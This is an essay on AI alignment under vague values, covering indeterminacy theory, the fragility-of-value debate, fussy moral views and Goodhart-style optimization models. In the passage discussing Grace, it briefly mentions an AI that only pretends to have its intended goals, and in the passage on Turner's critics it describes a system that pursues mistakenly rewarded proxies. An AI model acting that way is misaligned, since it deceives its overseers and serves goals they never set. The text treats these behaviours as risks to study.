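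The broader claim about misalignment also fails in clear cases. If the system converted every hospital into a paperclip factory, the result would be bad under every admissible sharpening of welfare, so the system would be misaligned however vague "welfare" is. For less obvious cases, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that human values define no unique target, but points out that we can, in principle, test whether a system is aligned with a *specified* target. The ministry can check whether its system maximizes welfare at 0.2. Choosing the target is a separate, normative problem, and a system can pass the test at 0.2 and still recommend the harsh drug.

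### Three kinds of advice

The ministry has to spend its budget even if no fact determines which plan is best. Williams illustrates this predicament with an election for party president. At a party, you said something to Mary about voting for her. You remember your exact words, but they were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so what you said is a borderline case of a promise. You have since learned that her opponent, Fred, has much better policies. Suppose you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. What should you do?

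Williams considers three families of answers. The first, held by epistemicists, treats the case as ordinary uncertainty about whether you promised. The second revises standard logic to allow sentences that are neither true nor false, both, or true to some degree. The third, which he developed, lets you make up your mind.

He explains the logical revisions with a bird that values blue objects. It can peck right and get one blue object, or peck left and get two borderline blue ones. If borderline objects are neither truly blue nor truly not blue, and the bird cares about how many things are truly blue, the left-hand pair is worth nothing and the bird should peck right. If borderline objects are both blue and not blue, the pair is worth two and the bird should peck left. If each is blue to degree 0.6, the pair is worth 1.2 and left is better, but at degree 0.4 it is worth 0.8 and right is better.

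In all these cases a vague value produces a definite score, which would undermine the no-error argument's premise that an option's real worth is unsettled. But Williams thinks the method doesn't extend naturally to weighing different goods against each other, and the ministry has to weigh life against pain.

These theories also need a rule for what to do when it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible. Williams argues that the versions with "neither" and "both" should then allow either choice, since nobody can follow the advice "do neither". But suppose you promised to bring the bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. It is hard to explain why with a theory that permits anything not truly forbidden, or one that permits anything truly permitted.

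With degrees of truth, you can choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree, which gives the right answer about the spoon. Williams considers this the best of the logical revisions, but he notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to choose the act most likely to be right, is known to fail. A doctor might know that one of two drugs will cure a patient and the other will kill him, but not which. The doctor should prescribe a third drug that merely relieves the symptoms, although it is certainly not the best. The rule fails because it ignores how bad each mistake would be.

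### Making up one's mind

Williams's own proposal began with a puzzle about survival in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014). A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that will make Omega rich. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If Omega is someone else, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90, because Alpha would have done better to spend the money on a party.

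If Alpha had a 50 percent chance of surviving, the expected values would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, Williams finds no comparable way to combine the figures. Alpha might always invest, never invest, invest only if Omega's reward is large enough, or sometimes invest and sometimes refuse when the offer is identical. Williams develops the last option. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if he never invested and as himself if he always did, though neither is determinately true. Investing only above a threshold fits best with theories in which truth comes in degrees. Williams presents this as a sketch of why inconstant behaviour is worth exploring, not as a proof that it is right.

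Making up your mind, in his sense, involves both picking an option and committing to the judgment behind it. If you decide to vote for Mary, you also judge that words like yours count as a promise, and resolve to treat them that way in future. Without that resolution, you could make a series of choices that leaves you worse off on any reading. Suppose the ministry has a painless programme worth 75,000 points and uses a weight of 0.2. Life support scores 80,000 at that weight, so the ministry gives up resources worth 2,000 points to switch. A year later it adopts a weight of 0.4, which lowers life support's score to 60,000, and it gives up another 2,000 points' worth to switch back. It now has its original programme and has lost resources worth 4,000 points by both formulas.

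*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* challenges this part of the theory. It argues that no norms of rationality essentially connect what a person does at different times, and it proposes alternatives to Williams's account. If the argument is right, the ministry's decision last year doesn't in itself oblige it to keep using 0.2, although the cost of switching may be a good reason to.

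Williams's rule is that you may perform any act that isn't determinately impermissible. He defends it by arguing that a critic could blame you for voting for Mary only by judging that you hadn't really promised, which would be as groundless as your judgment that you had.

The rule gives the no-error argument some of its best support. Under it, the ministry may settle on 0.2, and an objector who prefers 0.4 has only settled the question differently. But Williams doesn't think that all permissible choices are equally good. Someone who chooses arbitrarily could just as easily have done what she now thinks wrong, so she is an unreliable judge even if she chose well. He compares her to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still make great coffee. Moral agents, in his view, therefore avoid arbitrary choices where they can. He explains the spoon example this way. The rule allows either piece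 of cutlery, but a moral agent will bring the one with which she is certain to keep the promise.

### Before a person has settled her preferences

A person's own welfare may be indeterminate in the same way. Economists often measure it by asking what she would prefer if her preferences were consistent. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this question may have no answer until she has made her preferences consistent.

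In one of Thoma's examples, someone is choosing between a small flat with tasteful fixtures and a short commute, and a large one with tacky fixtures that is close to nature but far from work. They may choose the small flat after an annoying commute, and the large one if the estate agent's office has pictures of nature on the wall. Their desire for a tasteful flat is vague, and their attitudes don't determine how much space is worth an extra half hour of travel. Thoma grants that rationality requires them to settle on one consistent ranking and keep to it. But their desires may be compatible with several rankings, and rationality doesn't determine which to adopt.

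Attitudes to risk can be unsettled too. Many people would take €250 million for certain over a gamble that offers an 89 percent chance of €250 million, a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion to an 11 percent chance of €250 million. Standard decision theory treats this pair of choices as inconsistent. They could remove the inconsistency by becoming more cautious about the second choice or bolder about the first. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact about which change would reflect their real attitude to risk.

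The fallacy in Thoma's title is to infer that, because people ought to have precise preferences, their welfare can already be measured precisely. Rejecting that inference supports the premise that a vague value leaves no exact truth, but it also reveals an error that the no-error argument overlooks, which is claiming more precision than the facts allow. If the admissible weights give improvements ranging from 60,000 to 80,000 points, the ministry makes this error when it announces that life support will improve welfare by exactly 80,000. It would be more accurate to report the range.

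If someone settles her preferences by refining her underlying desires, her welfare becomes determinate, and there is then a true value that a plan can miss. A system that chose a flat for her last month made no mistake by her standards then, but the flat may be wrong by the standards she has since adopted. If she merely picks a ranking so that she can act consistently, her desires may remain as vague as before. Thoma thinks her welfare can then stay indeterminate even though her choices are precise.

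### Making up other people's minds

The voter in Williams's example makes up her own mind about her own words, but when an AI system spends a health budget, the people who will live with the pain may have had no say in how much weight it gets. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with several incommensurable values still has to choose one policy when it acts. The system can apply an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or leave each decision to human judgment, which the paper considers impractical at scale. The ministry's engineers chose a weighting when they wrote 0.2 into the formula.

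Thoma asks on what basis economists make preferences precise "on behalf of the population", and suspects that they tend to bring in their own values. For example, advocates of nudging often assume that people really want the healthier of two products, and some methods for correcting people's choices about risk assume that they would be risk-neutral if they thought clearly. There may be good reasons to favour health or risk neutrality, but economists who do so are no longer simply deferring to what people want. Thoma asks that they be open about this and subject to democratic control. The alternative, based on work by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, is to rank options only where people choose consistently across contexts or where a clear mistake explains the inconsistency, and to leave the rest unranked. A system using this method would intervene less often, but it could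 still make recommendations where people's interests are clear.

AI researchers often say little about whose judgments they use. Of the papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that relied on human raters, 77 percent didn't report how many raters they used.

A vote could give the ministry's choice of weight more authority, but it wouldn't deal with every conflict between people. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, points out that many moral disagreements are sharp rather than fuzzy, with large numbers of people on opposite sides. Any single goal meant to represent everyone's preferences would strongly conflict with the values of a significant fraction of humanity. Some of those people may think their opponents' position isn't an admissible reading of welfare at all, so they wouldn't accept that choosing between the two is a matter of making up one's mind.

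### Gap and regret without a true value

The main reply to the no-error argument is that the selection effect behind the curse doesn't require a true value. Let f be the sharpening that the system maximizes and g another sharpening on the same scale. Let i be the option with the highest score under f, and j the option with the highest score under g. By definition, f(i) is at least f(j), and g(i) is at most g(j). Therefore

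f(i) − g(i) ≥ f(j) − g(j).

The gap for the option that scores highest on f is at least as large as the gap for the option that scores highest on g. In the life support example, these gaps are 20,000 points and zero. The inequality follows from the two maximizations alone, so it holds whether g is the truth about welfare, another admissible formula or somebody's opinion.

Without a true value, though, we can't assume that the estimates are unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's proof, that assumption makes the right-hand side average zero, so the expected disappointment can't be negative. But two sharpenings may differ systematically. For example, if every plan relieved pain, all of them would score higher at 0.4 than at 0.2, and every gap would be negative. So the no-error argument is right that the theorem about expected disappointment doesn't carry over automatically. But regret can never be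 negative, and the ministry can calculate it at 0.4 without deciding whether 0.4 is correct. Relative Goodhart relies on this comparison.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and ask why a ministry that has settled on 0.2 should care about regret at 0.4. The answer depends partly on how the plan scores under the other sharpenings. Suppose that a drug adds 21,000 years of life and 100,000 years of pain, and that the eleven weights from 0.20 to 0.40 are all admissible. The drug is 1,000 points better than the present budget at 0.20 but worse at each of the other ten weights, by as much as 19,000 points at 0.40. If the only alternative is to keep the present budget, funding the drug isn't determinately wrong. Williams's rule permits it, just as it would permit a drug that did badly at 0.40 alone.

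His own treatment of the spoon suggests a stricter standard. If the ministry's duty is to leave people no worse off than they are now, a moral agent would keep the present budget, which certainly fulfils that duty, while the drug does so at only one weight in eleven. If the duty is to choose the *best* plan, neither choice is certain to fulfil it, and the example of the spoon doesn't help. The ministry would then need some reason beyond the choice being "not determinately wrong" to risk a loss of 19,000 points by one standard for a gain of 1,000 by another.

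The voter and the ministry also face borderline cases for different reasons. The voter has only two candidates and can't avoid the question of whether she made a promise. A system that searches millions of plans for the highest score at a weight of 0.20 is likely to favour plans that do especially well at that weight, and it may pass over plans that score nearly as well there and are good at all eleven weights. If moral agents avoid arbitrary judgments where they can, the ministry should at least look for a plan that is good at all eleven before it funds the drug.

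## The view that the damage is usually limited

At a weight of 0.4, life support is the wrong choice for the ministry, but it still leaves people much better off than the present budget does. Several writers think that most cases will be like this. They accept that a system that optimizes one version of human values will seldom do what is best according to the others, but they doubt that it will usually do something terrible.

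Proponents of this view are mainly arguing against Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, which Carlsmith (2024) examines at length in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky believes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. A system that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and one that cared about everything except contact with reality might keep people in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. He sometimes claims more generally that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness were a thousand bytes long and someone began to alter it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. That would be a serious problem for anyone with a vague value, because two sharpenings of happiness might differ by only a few bytes.

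### If small differences are ruinous, so are other people

Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for fragility as follows. A correct value function and a slightly wrong one may agree well among the options people normally consider, but a powerful optimizer searches a vastly larger set, in which they stop agreeing. The highest possible score on the wrong function is then no evidence of a high or low score on the correct one, so you should expect the chosen outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing. This reasoning resembles Steiner's extremal mechanism, but it requires the two functions to become unrelated at the extreme, not just to disagree more.

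The argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the same bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If they would still be content with this after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are as dangerous to him as a paperclip maximizer, the usual example of an AI system that turns everything into something worthless.

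Carlsmith's example of the hedonists, for which he thanks Carl Shulman, comes closest to a case of vague values. Classical utilitarians all want as much pleasure as possible, but on reflection they might split into groups that define pleasure slightly differently. One group would want to fill the universe with "hedonium-1", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible under its definition, and another would want "hedonium-2". If any small difference in values ruins an optimized future, each group must regard the other's universe as no better than one full of paperclips. That is hard to believe, because the groups agreed about everything until they tried to define pleasure exactly.

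How absurd it is depends on how the hedonists' conceptions of pleasure differ. Suppose that pleasure consists of excitement and contentment, and that a unit of matter can produce one unit of either. One group gives excitement a weight of 0.51 and contentment 0.49, and the other group reverses the weights. The first will fill the universe with excitement and the second with contentment. The two universes have nothing in common, yet each scores 0.49 per unit by the other group's formula, a regret of about 4 percent relative to the best possible score of 0.51. But if the second group holds instead that an experience without contentment isn't pleasure at all, the universe of excitement is worth nothing to them. The hedonists are a good counterexample to the claim that *every* small difference is ruinous, but some small differences may be ruinous.

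Carlsmith himself mentions two theories that look alike but lead to very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness and the least suffering, while strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, the first would aim for a universe of pure bliss and the second for an empty one. Only the classical utilitarian would be harmed if the other got their way. A universe of pure bliss contains no suffering, so the negative utilitarian has nothing against it, but an empty universe contains none of the happiness the classical utilitarian wants.

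The same reasoning applies to a person and her later self. Her values may change slightly but permanently after she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. If every such change is ruinous, she can safely trust only her present self to rule the universe. Carlsmith thinks the premises of the fragility argument lead toward this view, though he doesn't hold it himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks anyone who rejects it has to weaken a premise or add a new one.

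One could add that human values converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, predicts that the first AI minds will be messy collections of mechanisms whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith replies that this also describes people fairly well. Failed predictions don't correct a person's or a machine's choice of ultimate goals the way they correct false beliefs.

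Some readers accepted the conclusion and didn't find its consequences absurd, so an argument that relies on their absurdity does not persuade them. In the discussion that includes Steiner's comment, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader assigns zero value to giving part of the future to an average person's idealized wishes, the same as giving it to a paperclip maximizer.

Another reader in that discussion proposes a better reason for optimism about people. I may want you to get what you want, and then it doesn't matter much how far our other wishes diverge. The reader thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that this concern for others would survive reflection. It would protect the second group of hedonists if the first group cared about them as well as about pleasure. The ministry's formulas include nothing similar, since the one with 0.2 gives a plan no credit for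 doing well at 0.4.

Carlsmith leaves open whether value is fragile, and says that an answer would require a much better account of when and why the correlation between two value functions breaks down. He thinks that a great many people, given total power, would do far better than paperclips. If differences between people turn out not to be ruinous, that would be some evidence about how much the differences between people and AI systems matter. He is also wary of judging people by the universe they would build as dictator. Much of the danger comes from the dictatorship itself, and human societies have always relied partly on checks and balances to avoid testing what someone would do with total power. He finds only limited comfort in this, because AI may upset the balance of power, and a world shared among several systems with worthless goals might not be much better than a world ruled by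 one.

### How much difference is too much?

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "human values" covers a region rather than a single point, because people would probably have somewhat different values even after reflecting for as long as they liked. The same person might end up in different parts of that region depending on arbitrary features of how her reflection went. A future run by an AI system whose values fell inside the region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other human beings. An argument for AI risk therefore has to show that nobody can get a system's values close enough, not just that nobody can align it perfectly. Grace says it is unknown how close is close enough.

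This argument compares an AI's values with other people's, and Grace admits that a future chosen by someone else might still be a huge loss by your own values. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a later page written mainly by Grace, even presents variation in human values as a source of danger. Its example, like Alexander's, is a utilitarian and a religious believer who agree about reducing poverty but would each see the other's ideal future as a catastrophe. The page's one counterargument is that the two might agree after extensive reflection. Together, the two pieces imply that a slightly misaligned system may be no worse than a powerful stranger, but this is no reassurance to people who wouldn't trust a stranger with that power.

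Grace objects to the fragility thesis itself because Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. She likewise expects systems that learn values from many examples to make small errors throughout instead of one large omission.

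A simple formula makes the distinction exact. Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between pleasure, p, and novelty, n, and we judge the result by √(p·n). The best division is half and half, which scores 0.5. If the system instead maximizes p^0.6 · n^0.4, it puts 60 percent into pleasure and 40 percent into novelty, which scores 0.49, or 98 percent of the best. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, it still gets 60 percent of the best. It puts nothing into novelty, and so scores zero, only when the exponent on novelty is zero. Yudkowsky's example of boredom and Grace's reply are both correct about this formula. If the admissible sharpenings of a good life give pleasure any exponent from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on novelty, optimizing one of them never lowers the score on another by more than about 8 percent from its best.

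Grace adds that she can't describe a slight difference between utility functions that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster for a system to have a slightly different concept of justice, or to value satisfaction a little more relative to joy. The difficulty is partly that "slight" can be measured in two ways. A change in a weight is slight if it barely moves the scores. Yudkowsky measures the size of a change in bytes, and a few bytes can turn "experiences count only if they are real" into its opposite. People with vague values may be unsure about a clause like this as well as about a weight.

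Her analogy with faces also leaves out maximization. A system that produces typical faces imitates its examples, while one that searches for the highest-scoring face may find something grotesque, as in Steiner's example of the dog classifier. If a system has learned with only small errors, it will behave well when it imitates, but we can be less sure of how it will behave when it maximizes. Grace herself lists a worse problem, that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

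Jenner (2022) replies that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that they disappear if the case for risk is stated slightly differently. Jenner also argues that current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. That would not settle whether small differences in values are ruinous, since the methods could also fail by leaving large ones.

### Values that guide a search

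Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, attributes the danger to the kind of search an agent carries out. He uses the example of his brother, who cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way, to test the argument that optimization turns every imperfection into disaster. Turner reasons that either his brother's care is somehow perfect, or his brother would create a worthless future for him after becoming superintelligent, or the argument is wrong. He thinks the third is by far the most likely.

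His explanation is that the curse afflicts agents whose main aim is to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest. Such an agent has reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. An agent with its own values uses them to decide what to think about and what to do, and it tries to avoid errors in its own judgment. Someone who wants to have fun, for example, would reject a plan that merely tricks her into expecting fun. She would accept it if her only aim were to find the plan that she would *rate* as the most fun.

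So values don't have to hold up against every possible plan. A person who picks the most enjoyable of five ways to spend the day with his brother compares plans, but he doesn't search trillions of them for one that exploits a flaw in his idea of enjoyment. Turner grants that the optimizer's curse would apply to this person too if he rated that many plans and chose the highest-rated one, but thinks a sensible agent knows this and doesn't choose that way.

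Critics reply that this only moves the problem to how the agent generates plans. Even an agent that considers just three plans has to come up with them, and if its values are slightly off, those plans will serve the wrong goal. Suppose that trainers want a system to value diamonds but sometimes mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. It may come to value the pictures, and it will then pursue them with all its intelligence. Trying to avoid errors won't stop it, because it won't regard pursuing the pictures as an error.

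One of the critics' examples is about vagueness, though they don't say so. A system that really does value diamonds finds a way to make them with less energy, but the method leaves a few impurities. The system has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond, and the concept of a diamond doesn't settle this. It runs so many factories that even a tiny energy saving is worth a great deal to it, so it has a strong reason to make stones that only barely count as diamonds.

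Turner's distinction protects an agent against what it would itself count as mistakes, so it helps less when values are vague. Suppose the ministry's system cares about welfare and understands it as the formula with 0.2. When it funds the harsh drug, it isn't exploiting a flaw or deceiving anyone, and its concern for welfare gives it no reason to stop. It would have a reason if it valued welfare as people do, without a fixed weight for pain, and hesitated over plans whose merit depended on that weight. Turner's argument is therefore most reassuring about agents that nobody has required to adopt a single sharpening, and the ministry's system is the kind of agent he warns against.

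### Fussy views

Even if small differences were mostly harmless, the future might still lose most of its potential value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue for this in *No Easy Eutopia* without assuming that a slightly wrong value function leads to a worthless world.

They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and assign it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which makes it better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A moral view is "fussy" if, judged by that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 percent, supposing that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. It is "easygoing" to the extent that such futures are likely.

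Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and almost no suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which this world might fail to be mostly great, though most people would expect it to qualify. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists of good experiences, getting what she wants, or a list of goods that also includes knowledge and friendship. Today these theories have similar practical implications, because money, health and education promote wellbeing under all three. But a civilization that could design new kinds of minds might fill the world with blissful beings that know nothing and have no friends, and the theories would then conflict completely.

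Population ethics provides a sharper case. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before summing. Suppose one population has a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 1 each, and another has ten billion lives with a wellbeing of 50 each. In billions, the totals are 1,000 and 500, so the total view ranks the larger population higher. With a critical level of 2, the larger population is worth −1,000 and the smaller one 480. If no fact determines whether the critical level is 0 or 2, optimizing one admissible view can produce an outcome that another ranks below an empty world. The two formulas differ only by a small number per life, but the total view favors adding lives, so the damage can grow without limit.

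Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the *product* of several such factors, so a future that does badly on one factor has little value even if it does well on the others. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48.

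Their more systematic argument depends on whether value has an upper limit. On the unbounded views they find most plausible, value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good things. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because they expect the best uses of matter to produce far more value per unit than almost all others. Most of the matter would therefore have to go to something very close to the single best use.

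Bounded views seem more relaxed, because a future can approach the limit without being perfect. But much depends on what has the limit. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, then humanity adds a small amount x to a vast existing amount B. For a smooth function f,

f(B + x) ≈ f(B) + f′(B)·x,

so for practical purposes value again grows in proportion to x, and the view is as fussy as an unbounded one.

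The limit might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. Let f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x = 1 is the amount of good in one common-sense utopia, so a single utopia gets halfway to the limit of 1. Suppose a civilization fills an enormous number of star systems, N, with one utopia's worth of good each, and one further system's worth of its activity is as bad as each of those systems is good. If the view applies f to goods and bads separately, the total is f(N) − f(1), which is always below 0.5, so one system's worth of bad is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. If the view first subtracts the bads from the goods, the total is f(N − 1), which is almost 1.

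Only this last kind of view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it implausible. It implies that if a future with a million galaxies of good and a million of bad is worth no more than extinction, adding one pleasant solar system would make that future mostly great. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, but humanity might still hit the target, because people might aim for it deliberately or trade with one another until the holders of most views got most of what they wanted.

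Fussiness doesn't by itself show that optimizing one sharpening is bad for its neighbours. The definition of fussiness concerns futures that nobody has tried hard to perfect, and the product model draws its factors at random, but an outcome that scores highest on a closely related formula is not a random draw. For example, √(p·n) is also a product, yet a system that maximized a version with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 kept 98 percent of the value as measured by √(p·n). A target can be tiny compared with the space of possible futures and still contain the outcome that scores highest on a neighbouring sharpening, although the critical-level example shows that this outcome can also lie far from the target.

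### A tiny fraction of a very large number

The two sides often measure different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure regret by comparing a future with the best feasible one. Grace compares it with what other people would have done, and Carlsmith compares it with a future of paperclips. So people who say that most value will be lost and people who say that things will be fine may be describing the same world.

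Common-sense utopia is a world where the regret is almost total on an unbounded view, but the outcome is far from poor compared with the present. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give it a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view, a loss of 99.99 percent of what was possible, and 0.8 on a bounded one. It has a hundred billion happy people, while the Earth today has about eight billion, many of them unhappy. Even if everyone now alive were as happy as the utopians, the utopia would contain more than twelve times as much human wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such futures would be truly wonderful in absolute terms.

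Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than theirs because he expects almost nothing of worth, rather than a small share of the maximum value. Evidence that most views are fussy therefore doesn't show that value is fragile, and a view isn't easygoing just because a flawed future would be pleasant to live in.

The fractions also depend on the scale. Someone who splits her confidence equally among the unbounded view and two bounded views, both of which give common-sense utopia 0.8, could average the three figures and get 0.53. But this average assumes that the distance from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice. Aligning the scales differently can change which of two risky options looks better.

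Which measure matters depends on the decision. If the only alternative to optimizing one sharpening is to leave the world as it is, the main question is whether the outcome would be poor by the other sharpenings, and an outcome like common-sense utopia would clearly not be. If some other method would achieve half of the best possible score on every sharpening, regret matters a great deal, and settling for a ten-thousandth of the best score would be a very serious mistake.

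## When the chosen option scores badly under the other sharpenings

A system that maximizes one sharpening picks the option that scores highest under it. How well that option scores under another sharpening depends on how the two sets of scores are related among the highest-scoring options. People who disagree about the danger often make different assumptions about this relationship without stating them. A few small models make the assumptions explicit. Their numbers are made up, but published theorems support several of the conclusions.

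### Sharpenings that share most of their score

As before, f is the sharpening that the system maximizes and g another on the same scale. Each score splits, as in the regressional mechanism, into a part that the two share and a part of its own:

f = c + u

g = c + v

The ministry's harsh drug has a shared part c of zero, so its own parts are its two scores, 10,000 at a weight of 0.2 and −10,000 at a weight of 0.4.

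Smith and Winkler's proof relied on unbiased estimates, which sharpenings needn't be, but exchangeability can do the same job. Two sharpenings are exchangeable if swapping them would leave every probability unchanged, as when the ministry tosses a coin to decide which of its formulas the system will maximize. If i again scores highest under f and j under g, then

f(i) − g(i) ≥ f(j) − g(j).

The left side is the gap. The right side is the negative of what the gap becomes if the sharpenings trade places, so its expected value is minus the expected gap. Since the expected gap is at least as large as its own negative, it can't be below zero.

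Suppose both plans relieve pain. The first removes 100,000 years of pain and adds no life, so it scores 20,000 at 0.2 and 40,000 at 0.4. The second removes 10,000 years of pain and adds 25,000 years of life, so it scores 27,000 and 29,000. A system that uses 0.2 picks the second plan, and the gap is −2,000. A system that uses 0.4 picks the first, and the gap is 20,000. If the ministry tosses a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.4, the expected gap is 9,000. The expected regret is also 9,000, the average of 11,000 when the system uses 0.2 and 7,000 when it uses 0.4. These two averages are equal for any set of plans.

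The size of the gap depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose there are n independent options, scores under each sharpening follow a standard normal distribution, and an option's two scores have a correlation of r. If the highest of n scores is m on average, the option that wins under f has an expected score of m under f and rm under g. This follows from a result by the statisticians David and Galambos, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates. In the earlier example of ten plans, the correlation was 0.6, and the winner's score under g, 2.06, was about 0.6 times its score under f, 3.44.

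With 1,000 options, m is about 3.24. If r is 0.8, the winner averages 3.24 under f and 2.59 under g, so the gap and the regret both average 0.65. Both scores are still very good, since an average option scores zero, and the winner falls below zero under g in fewer than one search in ten thousand. Searching a million options widens the gap but raises both scores, to about 4.86 and 3.89. Even if r is 0.3, the winner among 1,000 options averages 0.97 under g, well above average. In this model, the winner's expected score under g is below that of an average option only if r is negative.

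The model also shows why the phrase "the tails come apart" can mislead. Among the top thousandth of options by f, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.33, down from 0.8 across all options, because these options differ so little in f. But they still average 2.69 under g. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They study a measure equal to a goal plus a discrepancy, both normally distributed and possibly correlated with each other. As the required score on the measure rises, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero among the remaining options, but the goal's average value keeps rising without limit if the goal varies more than the discrepancy does.

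However, an average option may be too easy a standard. People have spent decades improving the present health budget, so it isn't a random draw from all possible budgets. If the present budget scores 2.7 under both formulas, the winner is slightly worse under g, at 2.59, even though it beats nearly every other plan the system considered.

### When extreme scores come from the part that isn't shared

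Extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. A value six standard deviations above the mean is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the value might make it only eight times rarer.

Suppose that the shared part c is normal with a standard deviation of one, while the chance that u exceeds a large number x is 1/x³. A shared part of 20 will never occur in practice, but about one option in 8,000 has a u above 20. So nearly every option that scores 20 under f does so because u is large, and its shared part is what you would expect of any option. If v is unrelated to u, the option is only average under g.

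A cruder model shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose that 999 options in 1,000 have no own part. The rest have own parts in the hundreds, and these differ from one another by hundreds. The other sharpening, g, counts only the shared part. In a search of 100 options, the system has a 90 percent chance of finding none of these odd options, and its choice averages about 2.3 under g. In a search of 10,000, it almost certainly picks an odd one, and the average under g falls to about zero, losing all that the shorter search gained.

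*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives precise conditions for the earlier result about proxies with independent errors. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then the average true value among options with a proxy score above a threshold returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the outcome is on average no worse than picking an option at random. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, with c as the true value and u as the error, the score under g also returns to its average, provided that v is independent of both.

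The result would be worse for the ministry, because the parts that differ between its two formulas, 0.1P and −0.1P, are equal and opposite. If a few plans cause enormous amounts of pain, and the shared part is no higher for them than for other plans, the winner will resemble the harsh drug on a larger scale. A plan that adds 3 million years of life and 10 million years of pain scores a million points under one formula and minus a million under the other.

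The goal can also have a heavier tail than the discrepancy, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that optimization tends to remain useful in that case. If a handful of health programmes save vastly more healthy lives than all the others, a system will probably find them whichever admissible weight for pain it uses. People who expect the sharpenings to agree about the best options may be thinking of cases like this.

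*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between the two extremes, for true values that have an upper limit. Suppose the shared part is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an option has an extremely high score. If its shared part is 0, its own part must be one unit larger to reach that score, and the likely value of the shared part depends on how much rarer the larger own part is. If the own part is normally distributed, each extra unit makes it rarer by a growing factor, so the shared part is almost certainly 1. If the own part has a heavy tail, one more unit makes hardly any difference, so the shared part is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it has a Laplace distribution, whose tail is exponential, each extra unit makes it rarer by a constant factor. If that factor is 2.7, the expected shared part levels off at 0.73 and further search doesn't improve it.

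A high correlation between the sharpenings doesn't necessarily prevent this. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 options with six correlations between the measure and the true value. With errors from four heavy-tailed distributions, the true value of the chosen option rose and then fell as the search grew, at all six correlations. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and moved it to larger searches. With a fifth distribution, whose tail was only slightly heavy, the true value was still rising at 512 options, although the theory predicts an eventual return to the average.

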